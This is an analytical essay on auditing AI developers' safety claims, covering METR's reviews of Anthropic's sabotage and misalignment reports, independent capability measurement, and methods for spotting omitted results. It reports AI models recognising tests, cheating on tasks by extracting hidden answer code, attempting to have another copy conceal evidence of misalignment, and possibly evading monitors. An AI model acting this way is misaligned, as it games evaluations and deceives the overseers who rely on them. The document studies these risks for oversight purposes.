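METR disagreed most with Anthropic's claim about hidden reasoning. Anthropic had not specified how complex a task had to be for the claim to apply, and METR thought it might not cover something as simple as noticing a test. A model might also behave badly out of a trained habit, without ever putting a bad aim into words. The possibility that a model could notice a test also led METR to question the claim about dangerous goals, because Anthropic relied heavily on Opus 4's behaviour in alignment tests, which are less informative if a model can recognise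 them. METR rated both problems as significant but still considered the scenario unlikely, citing experience with previous models and Opus 4's limited abilities.

The third significant issue was missing information. Anthropic had rated how complex the harmful actions would have to be for two of the nine routes, sabotaging safety research and corrupting later models' training data, but had not explained how it reached the ratings. METR pointed out that the required complexity depends on a company's precautions. Without any, existing systems could conceivably carry out such sabotage.

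Some of the minor issues show how an auditor checks an inference. Anthropic had noted that people could trick Opus 4 with malicious instructions and had treated this as a sign of limited ability. METR replied that the two have little to do with each other. Anthropic had also cited experiments in which auditors found faults that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. METR thought this showed little, because the planted faults were broad, common and easy to trigger, while the real worry was rare or subtle faults. In both cases METR disputed what Anthropic had inferred from the experimental result, not the result itself.

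For Opus 4.1, METR based its verdict of low risk partly on information that the public could not see. METR described the risk as "low" in its summary and, for Anthropic's internal use of Opus 4, as "very low" in the main text. It gave no numbers, so readers can't tell whether it meant the two phrases to differ.

### The Opus 4.6 report and its two versions

METR reviewed the next sabotage report twice. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the text that Anthropic sent on February 11, and a second review with the same title and year covers a version from March 3. METR published both but recommended the review of the February text, because it assesses the report as METR originally received it. This choice is sensible because a developer can repair a passage after an auditor objects to it, and a review of the repaired text shows less about how well the developer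 reasons without help.

Anthropic again argued that the risk was very low but not negligible, this time using four general claims and an analysis of eight routes to catastrophe. METR saw the five passages Anthropic removed from the public version, read a draft of the company's internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions. It also used evidence from outside Anthropic, including its own measurements of the model's abilities and other researchers' published experiments.

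| Claim about Opus 4.6 | February 11 version | March 3 version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's current training is relatively unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent goals | Significant issues; mostly agree | Sufficient; agree |
| Anthropic's alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals | Sufficient; agree | Sufficient; agree |
| The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Significant issues; uncertain | Significant issues; uncertain |
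| The model's limits, together with safeguards, make ambitious harmful actions very difficult | Significant issues; agree | Significant issues; agree |
| Overall risk is very low but not negligible | Significant issues; agree | Significant issues; agree |

*METR's grades for analytical rigour, followed by its agreement. Adequacy of information was sufficient for all five claims in both versions.*

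METR readily agreed with the second claim, that Anthropic's assessment found no evidence of dangerous goals, because it only reports the result of a search. How much that result means depends on the third claim, that the search would have found such goals if they existed, and METR was uncertain about that. A reader who saw only the favourable grade for the second claim would greatly overestimate how much METR had accepted.

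One of METR's two major objections was that the alignment evidence was weaker than Anthropic believed. The model might have recognised that the test scenarios were artificial, and Anthropic had not analysed in depth how this would affect the model's behaviour. Testers inside and outside the company had also seen clearly misaligned behaviour, such as cheating. These incidents were not severe, but METR reasoned that if the assessment had missed some of them, it could also have missed more severe ones.

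METR also objected that Anthropic had shown very little about the upper limit of the model's abilities. Anthropic's main evidence was a small survey of its own employees, which METR did not think would reliably catch a worrying new ability. Anthropic also made few testable predictions about long tasks. The objection is serious because a report that argues risk is low because the model's abilities are limited needs credible evidence of those limits.

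Between the two versions, only the grades for the claim about training improved. In February, METR objected that Anthropic looked mainly at reinforcement learning as a source of bad goals, although other stages of training could also produce them. The March review doesn't include this objection, presumably because Anthropic had revised the passage. The grade for overall risk and both major objections stayed the same.

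Anthropic's private answers settled some of the smaller points. For example, Anthropic had scanned its training environments (the simulated tasks in which the model learns) for incentives to seek power, but METR at first found the information about this scan inadequate. Anthropic then disclosed that the scan had failed on 4% of the environments and that staff had briefly checked those by hand, and METR then downgraded the issue from significant to minor.

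In the public report, Opus 4.6 had done worryingly well on a test of whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. In another answer, Anthropic told METR that the experiment had methodological problems and that the true score was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more inclined to suspect errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

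When METR drops an objection because of information it received privately, it marks the objection "resolved by private correspondence". Readers can then count how often this happened, but they usually can't see the information, so they have to trust METR's judgment on those points.

### The misalignment section of the August 2026 report

By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its rating of misalignment risk from very low to low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on October 20. They described their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They had taken on the work before Anthropic announced employee-like access for METR and did not have that access. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed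 nothing from it.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. The internal version also included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, which led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

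This verdict rests mostly on one branch of the claim tree, the claims about what the models cannot yet do. Several of the August report's claims concern the absence of misalignment or the strength of safeguards, but the agreement of Jurkovic and colleagues depends less on those. Anthropic itself lists two ways the branch could fail: the models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes, and relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models grow. The agreement therefore lasts only as long as the models' abilities stay limited, and developers are working to remove those limits.

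METR accepted a conclusion of low or very low risk in all three reviews, but it criticized the supporting argument more harshly in 2026 than in the pilot, when it found the reasoning "mostly clear with a few issues". Someone who read only the verdicts would have missed this change. The reviews are not directly comparable, though, because they covered different models and METR saw much less in October 2026 than it had a year earlier.

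### Answers taken on good faith

METR took many of Anthropic's answers in the pilot on good faith. It acknowledged this when it published the review, and said its practices would not withstand a developer that tried to game the process.

METR's verification in the pilot was limited. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of effective compute. To check the assurance checklist, it arranged to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, so that a false statement might show up as a contradiction. Anthropic invited volunteers over its internal messaging system and allowed METR to contact them and other staff privately. By the time it published, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account had no substantial inconsistencies with the checklist.

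An auditor is unlikely to catch much with one interview. Suppose that 10% of the relevant staff know that an answer is wrong and would tell an interviewer. Interviewing one randomly chosen employee would then reveal the error 10% of the time, and interviewing ten would reveal it about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). These figures assume random selection, so they may not hold for volunteers. Ten interviews would probably also miss a misstatement that only two or three people know about.

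An auditor who can only ask questions depends on the developer's willingness to answer them properly, and even an honest developer can give a wrong answer. Anthropic's first answer about training pressure was mistaken, and METR learned of the mistake only because Anthropic looked again and reported what it found. A company that had answered carelessly and then declined to investigate would have looked better in the review than Anthropic did. Detailed questions still help, because they make a false answer harder to keep consistent and leave a written record that can later embarrass whoever gave it.

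### Separating the evidence from the analysis

In the pilot, Bowman and colleagues gathered evidence from across Anthropic and decided what it showed. METR then judged their argument. Some readers of the report argued in online forums that producing evidence and analysing it are different jobs, which perhaps should go to different bodies. The developer is well placed to run tests and record incidents because it has the models, the logs and the computing power. Deciding how much risk remains takes other skills, and the company's interest in a reassuring answer does the most obvious damage at this step. Under a full separation, the developer would hand over its evidence and an outside body would write the risk assessment.

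This would free the outsiders from the developer's framing. A reviewer who grades a list of claims tends to focus on those claims, and may not think of a danger that the developer left out. Several groups could also analyse the same evidence and disagree in public. METR, which favours part of this approach, has argued that outsiders should make their own assessments, with their own ideas of what could go wrong, in addition to checking developers' claims.

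The case against full separation is that writing an argument forces a developer to find out whether it is true. Anthropic corrected its answer about training pressure because its argument relied on readable reasoning and METR asked about that point. Staff who only supplied data might never have noticed the problem. The developer also decides whether to release the model, so it should have to explain in its own words why it believes the release is safe. A sensible compromise is for the developer to keep writing its argument but publish the evidence in a form others can use to write a competing one.

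In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) gives another reason to publish the evidence. Cotra worries that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing", because companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider can cleanly confirm or refute. There is also no settled method for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control.

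The complaint about structure only partly applies to Anthropic's reports, since METR could extract numbered claims from them and grade them. Cotra has a stronger argument about refutation. In both Opus 4.6 reviews, METR complained that Anthropic never specified what kind or frequency of misaligned behaviour would count as evidence of dangerous goals. Without such a standard, two careful auditors can grade the same results differently, and a reader who can't see the evidence can't tell which of them is right.

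An independent analyst who works only from published evidence is limited to what the developer chose to measure. If the developer's only evidence about a model's highest abilities is a survey of its own staff, the analyst can point out that the survey is weak, but getting a better answer requires another test.

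## Repeating the developer's tests and measuring independently

In the automated-research section of its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and cited a survey of people who used the model. METR reviewed the section and found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". It also thought the survey was weak evidence about risk, because the sample was small and the answer options were coarse. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because it had its own test results and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating any key field.

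### Ways to check a result, from cheapest to most expensive

The easiest check is to recompute a result from the developer's raw data. This catches miscounts and shows how much the result depends on choices in the analysis. An outsider did this to METR's own work in November 2026. METR rates models by their time horizon, which is how long skilled people need for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR had treated these human times as exactly known. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis with the uncertainty in those times included. The estimated time for horizons to double changed by less than 10% in every variation, but accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28 to 47%. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks, which could have biased the results,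 and asked METR for the data.

Recomputing results from the developer's data can't reveal a fault in how the developer produced that data. To find one, the auditor has to rerun the test, which requires the model, the tasks, the scoring rules and the software through which the model uses tools. Differences in that software can change a score. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up Codex, OpenAI's coding software. However, an exact rerun also repeats the developer's mistakes, so if the developer used a clumsy prompt or allowed too little time, an auditor who copies the setup will get the same low score.

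The auditor can instead keep the same tasks and put more effort into elicitation, with better prompts, more attempts, better tools or further training. A much higher score shows that the developer underestimated the model. An unchanged score is weaker evidence that the developer's estimate was right, because it shows only that this auditor could not do better in the time available. Elicitation takes skilled labour and sometimes special access. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the raw chain of thought and a "railfree" version of the model, presumably one without some of the usual safeguards.

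Running different tests usually costs even more, because someone has to write the tasks and pay people to attempt them for comparison. In return, the auditor no longer depends on the developer's choice of what to measure. New tests also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, which was near the upper limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

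Some claims in a risk report go beyond how a model performs on a test. How much AI speeds up a company's research, for example, also depends on the company's staff, computing power and way of working. Anthropic acknowledges that public benchmarks can't reveal this speedup and that measuring it takes direct evidence from inside AI companies. The auditor then has to measure it from internal records, which requires the most access. The auditor also can't control how the data were collected, because the company recorded them for its own purposes.

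### What can make a repeat test misleading

The auditor may have tested a different version of the model. In February 2025, one week before GPT-4.5 was released, METR received an earlier checkpoint, a version saved before training was complete. Results for a checkpoint may not hold for the released model. A product's name can also be ambiguous. After METR published its report on GPT-5, Sato, a member of its staff, told a reader that METR had tested the version called gpt-5-thinking and agreed that it would be good to specify this.

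Training on the test causes a different error. If a model has seen the tasks or close copies of them, its score partly measures memory. This makes the model look more dangerous than it is on a test of dangerous abilities, which is the more cautious error, but safer than it is on a test of good behaviour, and rerunning the test will repeat the error. An auditor can write new tasks, but usually has to ask the developer what was in the training data.

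Cheating by models can also make independent measurements unreliable. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that METR couldn't settle on a score. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40) when it counted cheating as failure, as it normally does. The estimate was more than 270 hours when it counted the same attempts as successes, and 71 hours (13 to 11,400) when it left them out. METR considered none of these figures robust. It still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research, but it based that judgment partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, along with the long-term trend.

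Models can recognise tests, which is a harder problem for auditors. A model that recognises a test might behave better than it would in ordinary use, or deliberately do badly if the test measures dangerous abilities. It will probably do the same when the auditor repeats the test, so matching results are no reassurance. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment and show substantial awareness of its situation.

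Auditors can read the model's reasoning for signs that it is holding back, or look at how it behaves in real work, where there is no test to recognise. OpenAI told METR about incidents from its internal use of GPT-5.6 Sol, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR took some comfort from these incidents, because a company that catches such open misbehaviour would probably catch worse. But METR said it could become more worried if a future model behaved much better, since that model might have learned to evade detection. METR thinks that distinguishing a well-behaved model from an evasive one requires deep access to the company's internal systems, and that ordinary testing before release can't do it.

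### The assurance checklist for GPT-5

METR's evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025 shows how written answers can help an auditor interpret a score. OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" alongside the testing, as Anthropic later did for its pilot report. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its measurements of the model's abilities, and its monitoring of the model's reasoning, were not misleading. METR had access to the model for four weeks before release. It also considered whether modest further development of GPT-5 could be dangerous, but did not assess the model's alignment or potential for misuse.

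METR used automated monitoring of GPT-5's reasoning to help establish that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. That inference depends on how OpenAI trained the model. Similarly, the meaning of a low score depends on whether the developer's staff have seen the model do better. An outsider can't learn these things by rerunning the test, but the developer can be asked to explain them in writing. If the developer can't answer, the auditor at least knows how the score might be wrong.

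METR withheld the checklist's exact wording and some of its details from the public report. Sato said that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions, but readers can't judge how precisely OpenAI answered. Such answers also have limited use. OpenAI gave METR updated answers to a later questionnaire for GPT-5.6 Sol, but METR still couldn't get a reliable time horizon because of how the model behaved during the test.

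### Measuring the pace of research at Anthropic

METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, published on November 5, 2026, is the most ambitious measurement from internal records. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that Anthropic had invited METR to examine its data. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reported that the work ran from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

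METR did not try Anthropic's unreleased models itself, and had not asked to (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*), so it relied on the company's scores for them. An error in how Anthropic ran its benchmarks would have carried over into METR's estimate.

The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. METR found that the scores of successive models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. A reader who redrew METR's graph estimated the recent trend at about 29 points a year (dprkay, 2026, *dprkay's Shortform*), which implies that the earlier trend was about 15 points a year.

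Outsiders could not have reached this result by testing only released models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the results from the public models alone could be explained by a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, its largest family of models, with no lasting change of pace. The internal models make that explanation hard to defend. They also raised the estimate from about 1.7, which Anthropic had published earlier, to about 1.9.

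### What the interval leaves out

METR gave a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for its main estimate. Brinsa points out that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Several other choices mattered at least as much.

| Analysis | Rate of improvement compared with the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
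| Other assumptions about the difficulty of tasks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| dprkay's version, with a one-time jump at Mythos | 1.63 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The figure ranges from 1.1, which would leave hardly any acceleration to explain, to 2.9 because an index of ability has no natural unit. If models master easy tasks in one year, medium tasks in the next and hard tasks in the third, whether progress has sped up depends on how far apart the index places the three levels. METR tried different assumptions about how difficulty is distributed and said that most fitted the data about equally well.

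METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which could make its later gains look too large, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an earlier analysis of Mythos Preview, raised the opposite possibility, that Anthropic optimises more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which inflates its scores on its own index. An outside body could help settle this by testing the unreleased models on benchmarks that Anthropic had not used.

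Analysts can also disagree about which models to include. In its work on whether AI progress has accelerated, Epoch AI prepares the data in four ways, including one that keeps only models that beat every earlier model and another that keeps only the main numbered releases. Forecasts also depend on the shape of the trend. dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one matched METR's data quite well. That combination implies less progress in next year's models than a lasting rate of 1.9 does, because the jump would not recur.

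METR's overall judgment of "around twice", which most but not all of its team shared, also rested on evidence that Anthropic redacted. METR wrote that much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so publishing it might not have settled whether the judgment was right.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

A faster rate of improvement doesn't show what caused it. Anthropic might have bought more computing power, hired better researchers or had a run of good ideas. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR also thought that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, and that other factors had probably played a larger role in late 2025.

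Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the current acceleration was due to AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that AI had led them to try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons. The 80% is therefore a subjective estimate by people who had seen the evidence, and METR described it as substantially uncertain.

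A rough calculation shows how much this figure depends on the benchmark estimate. If models are improving at 1.9 times the old rate, the increase is 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7. Without AI's help, Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. But if the true rate is 1.1, AI has added less than 0.1. The calculation assumes that the effects of the causes add together, but a new researcher with good AI tools may contribute more than the sum of what each would add alone.

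### Why employees report much larger gains

In informal Slack polls, where people voted with emoji, Anthropic's staff said that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Even if the answer were accurate, it would not contradict an estimate that the company's models are improving about twice as fast overall, because staff were describing only their own speed.

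*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) works out how much algorithmic progress must speed up for total AI progress to double its pace. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version. Better models come from more training compute and from better algorithms, and on a logarithmic scale their growth rates add. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If compute keeps its old pace and total progress doubles from two units a year to four, algorithms must contribute three, so algorithmic progress is three times as fast as before. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

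Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, and compute grows no faster than before, progress rises only with the square root of labour, so labour has to speed up by a factor of four to nine. Cotra raises this to roughly ten because the easiest ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. That is close to the staff's own figure of 12, but the match is weak confirmation because other plausible assumptions would have produced quite different numbers. *My picture of the present in AI* used similar reasoning earlier and estimated that a 1.6-fold speed-up in engineering raised overall AI progress by only 15 to 20%.

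People may also misjudge how much AI speeds them up. In a 2025 randomised trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI, although they believed it was speeding them up. AI tools have improved a great deal since then, and METR tried to repeat the experiment. But METR (2026) found the new data unreliable, mainly because many more developers declined to take part in a study that would have required them to work without AI. Their absence probably made AI look less helpful than it was.

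Other substitutes are no more precise. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI but estimated that the value of their work had increased by a factor of 1.4 to 2. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024 and calculated, under standard economic assumptions, that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagreed. None of these methods measures how much the models themselves improved, so METR needed Anthropic's internal scores.

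### What a single measurement can say about a risk report

METR's assessment mattered most for the automated research part of Anthropic's August report, because METR's doubt that the July models were still below the early warning threshold was based on the same access. An independent measurement can cast doubt on a developer's confident claim even when it is too imprecise to replace the claim with a firm number.

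The method is less useful for deciding a close case. As Cotra describes it, Anthropic's policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra believes that Anthropic has already passed this point, while Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently" do so. METR's estimates fall both above and below a factor of two, so they fit either view. The method could have shown that the threshold was still some way off if every reasonable analysis had given a figure below 1.3.

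METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and it is uncertain how far those gains carry over to open-ended work. The figures provide little evidence about whether Anthropic's safeguards work or whether its models are misaligned, and a company could report its pace of research accurately and still be wrong about both. The figures are for October, while Anthropic's report was about models from July. When research is speeding up, a company can cross its own threshold in three months.

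## How auditors detect results that were left out

A risk report can mislead even if every number in it is right, because the developer may have run other tests and left them out. Readers outside the company mostly can't check whether it did. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found Anthropic's August report moderately encouraging, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". To test that presumption, an auditor needs a second record to compare with the report, ideally one made before anyone knew the results.

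Developers want low scores on tests of dangerous abilities, so an auditor looks for missing runs (single executions of a test on one model) in which the model succeeded. Medical researchers, by contrast, look for missing trials in which a drug failed. On tests of safeguards or good behaviour, developers want high scores, so the auditor looks for missing low ones. It helps to write down which result in each test would be unwelcome to the developer before looking at any scores.

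### Antidepressant trials in a regulator's files

The best-known search for missing results is by Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*. They had an unusually good second record of the trials, from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use to support its application, including the exact methods of collecting and analysing the data. It later reports the results obtained by those methods and submits the raw data, which FDA statisticians reanalyse.

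Turner and colleagues searched for a journal article on each of 74 registered trials of 12 antidepressants, which involved 12,564 patients. If they found none, they asked the drug's manufacturer, eventually by certified letter with a deadline, before counting the trial as unpublished.

| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Article agrees with the FDA | Article presents the trial as positive, against the FDA's verdict | No article |
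|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

A doctor who read only the journals would have seen 48 positive trials out of 51, or 94%. The FDA counted 38 positive trials out of 74, or 51%. The average benefit over placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals, 32% higher than the 0.31 in the FDA's full data. For individual drugs, the published benefit was 11% to 69% higher.

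The drugs still outperformed placebo when the missing trials were included, so selective reporting had changed the size of the effect but not its direction. Size often matters in a risk report, because the developer has to show that a model falls below a capability threshold.

In 11 of the trials, the planned main outcome showed no significant benefit, but the published article presented a different, positive outcome as the main one. Nine of the 11 articles omitted the planned outcome altogether. An auditor who checked only whether each trial had been published would have passed all 11.

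Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had not submitted the unfavourable trials or journals had rejected them. An AI developer publishes its own risk reports, so a journal's rejection cannot explain a missing result. There is some evidence that drug companies have improved. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) found that articles on newer antidepressants agreed with the FDA on all 15 positive trials and on 7 of the 15 negative ones. Articles on the older set agreed on only 3 of the 36 trials that the FDA had judged negative or questionable.

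### Comparing a report with a plan

Researchers preregister a study by depositing a dated plan before they see any results. An auditor can then check whether each item in the plan appears in the report. For a test of a dangerous ability, a useful plan would name the version of the model, the tasks, the tools and time the model gets, the number of attempts and the scoring rule. It would also set the score that crosses the threshold and the point at which testing stops, so that the developer can't choose either after seeing the results.

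Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, compared planned outcomes with reported ones for every trial that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in late 2015. All five journals had endorsed the CONSORT guideline, under which researchers should report every planned outcome and declare any change. Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) had discrepancies that called for a correction. The trial researchers had correctly reported 76% of their planned main outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones. They had also added 365 outcomes without declaring them as new, an average of 5.4 per trial.

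Checking each trial took one to seven hours. The team looked for a protocol dated before the trial began, but only 29 trials had a public one. For the rest, the team used the last version of the trial's registry entry from before the trial began. One person extracted the outcomes, a second checked them, and a senior clinician repeated the work. The team also posted its coding sheets online so that anyone could dispute them, and it knows of two errors among the 756 discrepancies it identified.

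The 87% doesn't measure how many trials were biased, because Goldacre and colleagues deliberately did not judge motives or whether a discrepancy could harm patients. If researchers had openly declared a change, the team counted the outcome as correctly reported, because there are often valid reasons to depart from a plan. The project also showed that finding an omission doesn't guarantee a correction. The journals published 23 of the 58 correction letters, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none. The *New England Journal* replied that it uses its judgement to decide which outcomes to report.

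AI auditors usually have less to compare the reported results with. A developer's safety framework is often the closest thing to a prior plan, but a promise to assess a category of danger, such as help with biological weapons, is much less specific than a promise to run a particular test with a particular passing score. A developer can replace an awkward test with an easier one and still keep the broader promise. Cotra complains that companies rarely make claims an outsider can clearly refute, and this applies to their plans too.

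Developers also change their frameworks. Anthropic's August report has a section on changes to the company's policy since the previous report, including changes to the thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. This is proper under COMPare's rule because Anthropic declared the changes. An auditor still has to find the version that was in force when each test began, as Goldacre's team did with registry entries, and ask why any threshold changed, because raising a threshold after testing can turn a failure into a pass.

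An auditor who is involved early enough can ask the developer to write a detailed plan for the assessment and file it with the auditor in confidence. This protects commercial secrets and gives the auditor a fixed record to compare with the reported results.

### Comparing versions of the same report, and one report with the next

An auditor can also compare the public report with the developer's private version, as METR did for the pilot report. That comparison led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers who can't see the private version have to rely on the auditor's description of the differences. In its November assessment of research at Anthropic, METR included a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss, but it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

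Auditors need the developer's permission to compare the private version of a risk assessment with the public one. They can find only results that the private version includes, so this comparison won't reveal a test that staff left out of both.

Anthropic has tried to search more widely with one of its own models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked whether a draft section of the August report misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what Anthropic knew. After 24 minutes, the model produced an answer that called the section candid and largely faithful, but described part of it as "more reassuring than the full record supports". A mechanism for excluding data had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training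 data. The answer also criticized Anthropic for fully redacting a particularly informative incident when it could have described it in general terms, and Anthropic published these criticisms.

No human reviewer could search that much material in 24 minutes. But Anthropic chose the question and the records, and its own model did the reviewing. Hidden aims in a model are among the dangers the report is supposed to assess, and a model that had them would be a poor choice for this job. The method would be more convincing if an outside auditor wrote the questions, used another company's model as well, and followed up on the findings by hand.

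Anyone can check a new system card for missing tests, without special access, by listing every test in the previous card and looking for each in the new one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published in October, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, make this fairly easy because their contents lists name individual tests. One test, Blocker Deception, appears in both, and the November card also has a change log.

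A test can be missing for innocent reasons. In *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) collected 22 model and system cards and found that developers often test different things, and may use different versions, tools or settings even for the same benchmark. Developers also replace a benchmark when the leading models all score near the maximum, because it no longer distinguishes between them.

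A missing test therefore only gives the auditor a reason to ask questions, such as whether the developer ran the old test on the new model anyway, and with what result. If the developer says the test had become too easy, the auditor should look at what it measured. A near-perfect score on a mathematics benchmark is harmless, but on a test of hacking or virology it is an unfavourable result and belongs in the report.

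### Traces in the published numbers

Sometimes an auditor has no second record, only the published results. Statisticians have devised ways to look for signs of missing studies in these.

A funnel plot shows each study as a point, plotting the size of the effect it found against its precision, which depends mostly on the number of participants. Large studies should cluster near the true effect and small ones should scatter evenly on both sides, forming a funnel. If small studies with disappointing results are missing, one side looks empty. An excess-significance test adds up each study's chance of finding a significant effect, given its size, and compares this expected number of significant results with the number reported.

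The journal articles on antidepressants can illustrate the second method. If each of the 51 published trials had a 70% chance of a positive result, about 36 should have been positive, but the articles presented 48 as positive. The probability of 48 or more would be roughly 1 in 40,000, so that count would be strong evidence that some results were missing or misdescribed.

Suppose a risk report contains five tests, each with a 70% chance of a reassuring result. Even with nothing left out, all five will be reassuring 17% of the time (0.7⁵), so an auditor could not accuse the developer of omitting results on that basis. A funnel plot would not help either, because statisticians generally want at least ten studies before testing one for lopsidedness, and the studies have to estimate the same quantity. A risk report might have one test on viruses, one on hacking and one on deception, with no common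 scale.

These methods are unreliable even when there are plenty of studies. Turner and colleagues noted that no available test was known to reliably detect selective reporting or rule it out. One reason may be that a funnel plot works best when the missing studies are small, and the unpublished antidepressant trials in their data were about as large as the published ones (a median of 146 patients versus 153). A funnel plot can also be lopsided for reasons other than missing studies, such as small studies having enrolled sicker patients.

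### Publishing the best of many attempts

Some omissions leave no visible gap in a report. If a developer runs a test 20 times and publishes one score, the report still includes the test as promised, and readers can't tell that the other 19 scores are missing.

Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote on anonymous models, is the best-documented AI example. Singh and colleagues discovered the private variants there only because the site showed them to ordinary visitors under assumed names. Between January and March 2025, they collected about 5,800 comparisons and worked out which companies the models belonged to. They found 27 variants from Meta, or 43 including those on the site's separate leaderboard for image-reading models. A test that a developer runs on its own computers wouldn't leave such evidence.

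The team submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models to see how much picking the best score could help. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. The paper also simulates the gain from testing many variants, but its figures conflict. It gives a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants in one place and about 100 points from 10 variants in another.

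The site's operator, now called LMArena, disputed much of this. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the size of the simulated gain came entirely from a spread of scores that the researchers had picked arbitrarily. LMArena's own simulation, based on real votes, gave a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The company also said that the identical copies' scores were within the normal margin of error, that any developer could test variants, and that it had published its policy in March 2024. LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that a developer who tests many variants may pick one that really is better, which is what a benchmark is for, or one that was merely lucky, whose score continued voting will soon correct.

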